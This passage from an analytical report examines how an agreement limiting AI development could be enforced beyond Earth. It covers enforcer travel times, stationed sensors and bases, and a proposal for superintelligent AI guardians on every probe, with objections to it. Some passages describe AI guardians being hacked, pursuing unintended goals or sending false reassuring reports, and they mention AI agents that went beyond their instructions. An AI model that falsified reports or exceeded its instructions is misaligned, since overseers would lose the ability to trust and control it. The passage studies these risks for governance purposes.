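| Mars | 0.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Ceres | 1.5 years | 2.7 years |
| Jupiter | 2.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Saturn | 6.2 years | 7.3 years |
| Uranus | 16 years | 17 years |
| Neptune | 31 years | 32 years |

A project that takes less than 60 days finishes before enforcers can arrive, even in low Earth orbit, so its developers gain nothing by going to Neptune. If a project takes more than 32 years, enforcers can reach it at any planet before it finishes, even on the slowest ship. Distance matters only for projects between these lengths, and going farther helps developers most when the work takes between one and about thirty years.

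Faster ships would narrow this range. If enforcers had the imaginary 0.01 g ship, which reaches Neptune in 157 days, distance would matter only for projects lasting between about 60 and 217 days. A slower response raises both ends of the range. With a K of 27 months, any project shorter than that would succeed even in Earth orbit, and a developer near Neptune could finish a project of up to about 33 years before enforcers arrived.

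The boundary would also move inward during a long agreement, because P shrinks as methods improve and chips accumulate. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, the time a violator needs falls by about half in the first two years. If, purely for illustration, the ten-year project's time kept halving every two years, enforcers who could at first reach Saturn in time could no longer do so after two years, when a new project would take five. After four years they could no longer reach Jupiter in time, and after six they could no longer reach Ceres in time and would seldom reach Mars in time. After eight years, new projects would take about seven and a half months, and the Moon would be the farthest place where enforcers from Earth could still stop one.

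## Enforcers and monitors stationed in advance

A ship that leaves Earth after an alarm needs about 16 months to reach Ceres and stop there, while a ship already in the asteroid belt might need one month. Enforcers could avoid most of the journey by sending people or machines out before anyone breaks the agreement, and could save more time by letting them act without asking Earth first. Each step also intrudes further on the people who live and work out there.

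### Cargo checks, sensors and inspectors

Inspection can begin at the chip factory. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China order chip companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both send auditors to check. Inspectors can also check cargo at launch sites. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 100,000 chips in their servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes, which an honest inspector would be unlikely to miss. But the 38 chips that could run a stolen 3-trillion-weight model fit in five servers, which together weigh less than a small car.

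Enforcers could install a power meter or a heat camera at a site whose owner has declared it. That might cut the time to first notice from months to a day, if someone reads the data. Neither device could show what the chips were computing, but resident inspectors could find out from the machines' logs and the engineers. The inspectors would rely on the site's owners for air and heat, though, and might wait more than a year for a ship home.

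Sensors save little time if the force still has to come from Earth. The last section allowed 60 days for everything except travel. Suppose enforcers spend 30 of those days noticing the project and 30 deciding what to do and shutting it down. For a site at the distance of Ceres, the table shows how long a project must last for enforcers to stop it in time, assuming a launch window is open.

| Stationed in advance | Noticing (days) | Deciding and stopping (days) | Travel (days) | Project must last longer than |
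|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 473 | 533 days |
| Sensors at the site | 1 | 30 | 473 | 504 days |
| Armed bases in the belt | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 days |
| Sensors and armed bases | 1 | 30 | 30 | 61 days |
| Inspectors who can shut the site down on orders from Earth | 1 | 30 | 0 | 31 days |
| Guards with standing orders to act alone | 1 | under 1 | 0 | about 2 days |

Only guards with standing orders could stop the 14.5-day project. But sensors, inspectors and guards can watch only the sites that enforcers know about. Enforcers would have to rely on the bases against an undeclared site.

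### Bases in the asteroid belt

The 30-day journey in the table assumes ships that travel at 50 km/s, which cover 0.87 AU in that time. If enforcers space their bases evenly around a circle R AU from the Sun, and their ships can reach d AU, the number of bases they need is

bases = π ÷ (2 × arcsin(d ÷ 2R))

For a circle at 2.7 AU, in the middle of the belt, this gives 9.7, so enforcers at ten bases could reach any point on the circle within 30 days. To cover the width of the belt, from 2.1 to 3.3 AU, they would need 15 bases on the same circle. Many asteroids also follow tilted orbits, and covering half an AU above and below the plane raises the number to 25. Pallas, one of the largest asteroids, moves more than 1 AU out of the plane and would still be out of reach for part of every orbit.

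Enforcers coming from Earth would arrive more than a year after the 145-day project in the belt succeeded. Enforcers from these bases would stop it on day 90. If noticing, deciding and stopping took 96 days, as long as the Medicare incident took to reach a briefing, they would finish on day 126, still in time. If governments took six months to decide, as in the invented example, the project would succeed however many bases there were.

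The ships are a bigger problem. A chemical rocket would have to weigh about 86,000 tonnes for every tonne it brought to 50 km/s. Enforcers have 85 days for the journey, though, so they could use slower ships and more bases. Chemical engines can reach 10 km/s, and at that speed ships from 18 bases could hit any point on the circle in time. If the ships had to stop, they would need half their delta-v for braking, and the number of bases would rise to 35. Even more would be needed in practice, because asteroids typically pass one another at about 5 km/s and a ship would have to match its target's motion.

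A one-tonne interceptor that can reach 10 km/s weighs about 10 tonnes with fuel, roughly the payload that one refuelled Starship could bring to a stop at Ceres. Stationing one interceptor at each of 18 bases would take 288 launches, assuming 15 tanker flights per ship. That would take SpaceX 58 years at five launches a year, or about 19 months at the 180 a year that Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s.

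The bases must also leave years ahead. Because Earth circles the Sun faster than the belt does, the launch date determines where on the circle a base ends up. Ten launches spread over about 15 months would fill the circle evenly, and each flight would take 15 months, so the last base would arrive about 29 months after the first left. The 2.25-year project takes 27 months, so enforcers who began stationing bases on the day it started would not have finished when it succeeded.

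Planets are easier to guard than belts. The large moons of Jupiter lie within 2 million km of it, so one base could reach any of them within days. Far more bases are needed far from the Sun. If enforcers travel at 50 km/s and must arrive within 30 days, covering a circle through the Kuiper belt at 40 AU takes about 145 bases. The Oort cloud surrounds the Sun on all sides, so covering even a thin shell of it at 3,000 AU would take at least 48 million.

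### An AI guardian on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending an enforcer with the settlers. The name refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Forethought worries about three harms that one settled star system could do to everyone else. It could waste resources in a race to claim as much space as possible, set off a physical catastrophe that spreads through the galaxy, if physics allows one, or create suffering on an enormous scale.

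The arrangement would work as follows:

1. Every probe leaving the solar system carries a guardian, a superintelligent AI that enforces a short code of prohibitions. Governments may hold probes back until people have thought carefully about the guardian's design and the code.
2. At the destination, the guardian keeps a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to defeat any challenger. To keep it, the guardian may have to monitor the growth of industry and any new superintelligence.
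3. The guardian, or a delegate it trusts, audits how settlers use computing power and other resources, and prevents forbidden activities.
4. No probe may leave the new colony without a copy of the guardian, or in breach of any rules against wasteful racing.
5. Legitimate authorities can change the code by message, for instance after a vote or when someone discovers a new danger.

Forethought also suggests that settlers could ask guardians to enforce contracts between star systems. It wants the expected number of guardian failures, over all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. That standard is demanding even inside the solar system. With 1,000 distant sites over 30 years, keeping the expected number of failures to 0.01 would require each guardian to have at most a 1-in-3-million chance of failing in any year.

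Forethought wrote the proposal for other stars, where some of its reasons apply much better than they do here. Its main reason for local force is that news of a crime could take millions of years to reach another galaxy, too late for anyone to punish it. In the solar system, news takes hours, but ships still take months or years. Guards at the site would therefore be useful against any project shorter than the journey, though they would not have to be independent of Earth. A guardian in the asteroid belt could get an answer from Earth in 20 to 70 minutes. Governments could let it halt chips without asking, since a halt could be reversed the next day, but require it to ask before it destroyed anything.

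Forethought cites a historical estimate that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Soldiers could travel as fast as the news then, but today a message reaches Ceres in under an hour and a crew takes 16 months, several times longer than the voyage to Australia. Applied to message delay alone, the estimate might therefore overstate how far Earth could govern, because light covers about 15,800 AU in three months, enough to reach the planets and even the inner Oort cloud.

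Forethought also argues that among billions of galaxies, someone is statistically certain to go wrong even if each star system is very safe. This argument is weaker in the solar system, which might have only a few hundred settlements, but the agreements in this reference fail if even one project succeeds. Forethought's concern that guardians who arrive late may find a colony that can outrun or overpower them applies fully here. *How to make the future better*, also from Forethought, adds that a country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by seizing unowned resources inside the solar system.

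If the danger is AI, some of Forethought's proposal would have to change. A slow ship with 38 chips and a stolen model would be a threat, so the proposal's exemption for probes that travel very slowly or carry no self-replicating machines would have to depend instead on the number of chips aboard. The guardian is also a superintelligence, which MIRI's halt would forbid and Plan A would permit only around 2040, when its restriction ends. While a limit was in force, any guardian would have to be a weaker system, and Forethought's assumption that it could defeat every challenger would be doubtful.

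### Governance before departure

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, wants to ban interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern it, because small risks add up across settlements. If each settlement has a 1% chance of causing a galaxy-wide disaster, ten independent settlements have about a 10% chance between them, and a thousand are almost certain to cause one. Stone thinks creating a superintelligence may always carry this kind of risk, even after others have built safe ones, because destructive technology tends to be stronger than defence.

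To prevent this, a governance system would have to spread ahead of the settlers, or at least with them, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also need to know every route to disaster, see anyone who took one, and have the power to stop them. Stone says the last three conditions basically describe God, and admits that such a system has "very authoritarian vibes".

Stone also argues that a first launch might not be the point of no return, because early interstellar ships would be slow and faster ones could leave years later, catch up and invite the settlers to join. In the solar system, later ships could overtake earlier ones only on trips to distant places. If the builders take the route that needs the least fuel, and enforcers wait as long as a full cycle for a launch window before sending fly-by interceptors, the interceptors would reach Jupiter about six months before the builders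 and Saturn about two and a half years before them. They would reach Ceres up to five and a half months after the builders, and Mars more than a year and a half after them. To be in the belt or on Mars before the builders, enforcers would have to be stationed there in advance.

*Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that if different groups rush to settle beyond Earth without much governance, later agreements among all of humanity, such as a ban on a dangerous weapon, could become far harder to reach. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* would rather experiment in stages before anyone leaves the solar system, giving people about ten times more resources at each stage and seeing what went wrong before moving to the next. Experiments would give better evidence than thinking in advance, but it might be hard to withdraw a failed arrangement from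 the people living under it.

### Objections to a guardian

Forethought accepts that its proposal could lock in bad rules. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let violators evade or alter it. Forethought replies that nobody should fix a final code without long reflection, and that the alternatives, such as an AI that makes every important decision, would lock in more. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. This is much easier inside the solar system, where a message could end a guardian's authority within hours. But anyone who steals the authorization codes for such messages could also switch the guardian off.

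If every guardian had the same design, one flaw could affect them all, and guardians of that design would hold decisive power everywhere. Forethought suggests using different designs, but notes that each additional design is another chance of a flaw that lets a settlement go rogue. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere means a 1% chance that all sites fail together. With ten designs, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is flawed, and then a tenth of the sites fail. Ten designs are therefore worse for an agreement that a single violator can defeat. Another option is to put two different guardians at every site, either of which could halt the chips. Both would fail only one time in 10,000 if their flaws were independent, but there would be more false shutdowns.

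The loss of freedom is a harder objection to answer. The investor Peter Thiel has praised space as an escape from politics on Earth, and a guardian would close off that escape. Forethought says that guardians might have to watch every large industrial facility, but hopes that they could leave individuals alone. It would let settlers govern themselves in all other matters, and would have the guardians switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. That condition would never be met within the solar system. Guardians would also have to look much more closely for dangerous AI than for shipyards, since 38 chips would fit in a cupboard.

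Forethought agrees that no government should have such surveillance powers today. It expects people will eventually build AI systems that provably do only what their instructions allow, and says it would probably oppose the plan without that guarantee. Nobody can offer that guarantee now, and in 2026 OpenAI's own agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions on computers the company controlled.

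### Guards who change sides

A guard far from Earth can be bribed, threatened or deceived. Inspectors who have lived with the settlers for years may come to sympathise with them. An AI guard could be hacked, or its goals could differ from what its makers intended. A guard who has changed sides can be worse than no guard, because enforcers who keep receiving reassuring reports may stop checking in other ways.

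Telescopes can check a guard's reports independently. If a guard reports that a site uses 10 MW and the site gives off 140 MW of heat, the report is false. But a stolen model running on 53 kW would add too little heat to notice. Enforcers could also renew the chips' licences only while the guard's reports keep arriving, so that the chips would stop if the reports did. That would protect enforcers against a guard who disappears but not against one who keeps sending false reports.

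A captured armed base is itself a danger, since its ships could attack lawful mines. The ten bases on the circle could police one another, but the nearest neighbours would be 1.7 AU away, and their ships would take 58 days to arrive at 50 km/s. If an AI guardian were good enough to do AI research, enforcers would have delivered a finished dangerous model to the site, along with the chips to run it. Protection against theft would then depend entirely on how well the guardian's makers had sealed its hardware.

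*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar AI to keep the peace on Earth and suggests ways to divide its power. One system could decide what to do, a second could check that the action was within the rules, and a third could carry it out. Alternatively, a Chinese guardian could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. The proposal does not specify how the two would settle a disagreement. If they disagreed about a site in the belt, people on Earth could settle it within hours, and the chips could stay switched off until then. If both guardians had to consent before the chips restarted, a thief would have to capture both.

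### What space law allows

According to *Outer Space Treaty*, a State Department history by the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance, the United States proposed international verification of tests of space objects in early 1957, months before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In 1963 it supported a United Nations resolution against weapons of mass destruction in orbit, even though the resolution had no provisions for verification, because it judged that its own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. Tracking would be less useful for monitoring a data centre in space, because its orbit doesn't show what its chips are computing.

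The Outer Space Treaty has 115 parties. Article VIII, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, leaves a registered object under its state's jurisdiction. Article VI, quoted in Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty*, makes states responsible for private activities in space and requires them to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". Article XII requires states to open their stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable advance notice. Under Article XI, states agree to tell the United Nations about the nature and locations of their activities as far as is feasible. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* quotes both Article XI and Article XII.

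Article XII would cover a data centre on an asteroid but not one flying freely in orbit. *Artículo XII*, a legal commentary by Smith, examines each of the article's conditions separately, including the consultations required before a visit. Those conditions suit a friendly tour of a research station, but the notice would warn the builders of a rogue project, and a state that refuses visits could not easily demand them under the reciprocity rule. The treaty also sets no deadline for admitting visitors, creates no inspectorate and gives visitors no right to examine what a computer is doing. If the visitors found a forbidden model, Article VIII would still leave control of the site with the state that registered it, which might be the project's sponsor.

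The 1979 Moon Treaty would go further. The Space Studies Institute notes that its right to inspect does not depend on reciprocity and that the same rules extend to other bodies in the solar system. American critics complained that the treaty would expand foreign governments' right to inspect US facilities, and the biggest space powers never joined.

Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states may use celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes and may not station nuclear weapons anywhere in space, according to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for outer space. Article IV also forbids military bases on celestial bodies, so enforcers could not put one on an asteroid. The treaty does not prohibit them from keeping ships with conventional weapons in orbit around the Sun.

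Amending the treaty requires acceptance by a majority of its parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. In *AI in Outer Space* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026), the space-law specialist Azcárate Ortega compares the treaty to a constitution that other rules have to fill in. She points out that two states did most of the negotiating in the 1960s, that agreement among 193 is much harder now, and that diplomats have held little discussion dedicated to AI in space.

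A coalition could use Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty instead of amending the treaty. Each member already has to authorise and supervise its companies in space, so it could refuse a launch licence to any company that would not accept sensors or resident inspectors for the life of the site. Every company launching from a member's territory would then have agreed in advance to the visits that Article XII does not guarantee. These licence conditions would not cover a government outside the coalition that has its own rockets.
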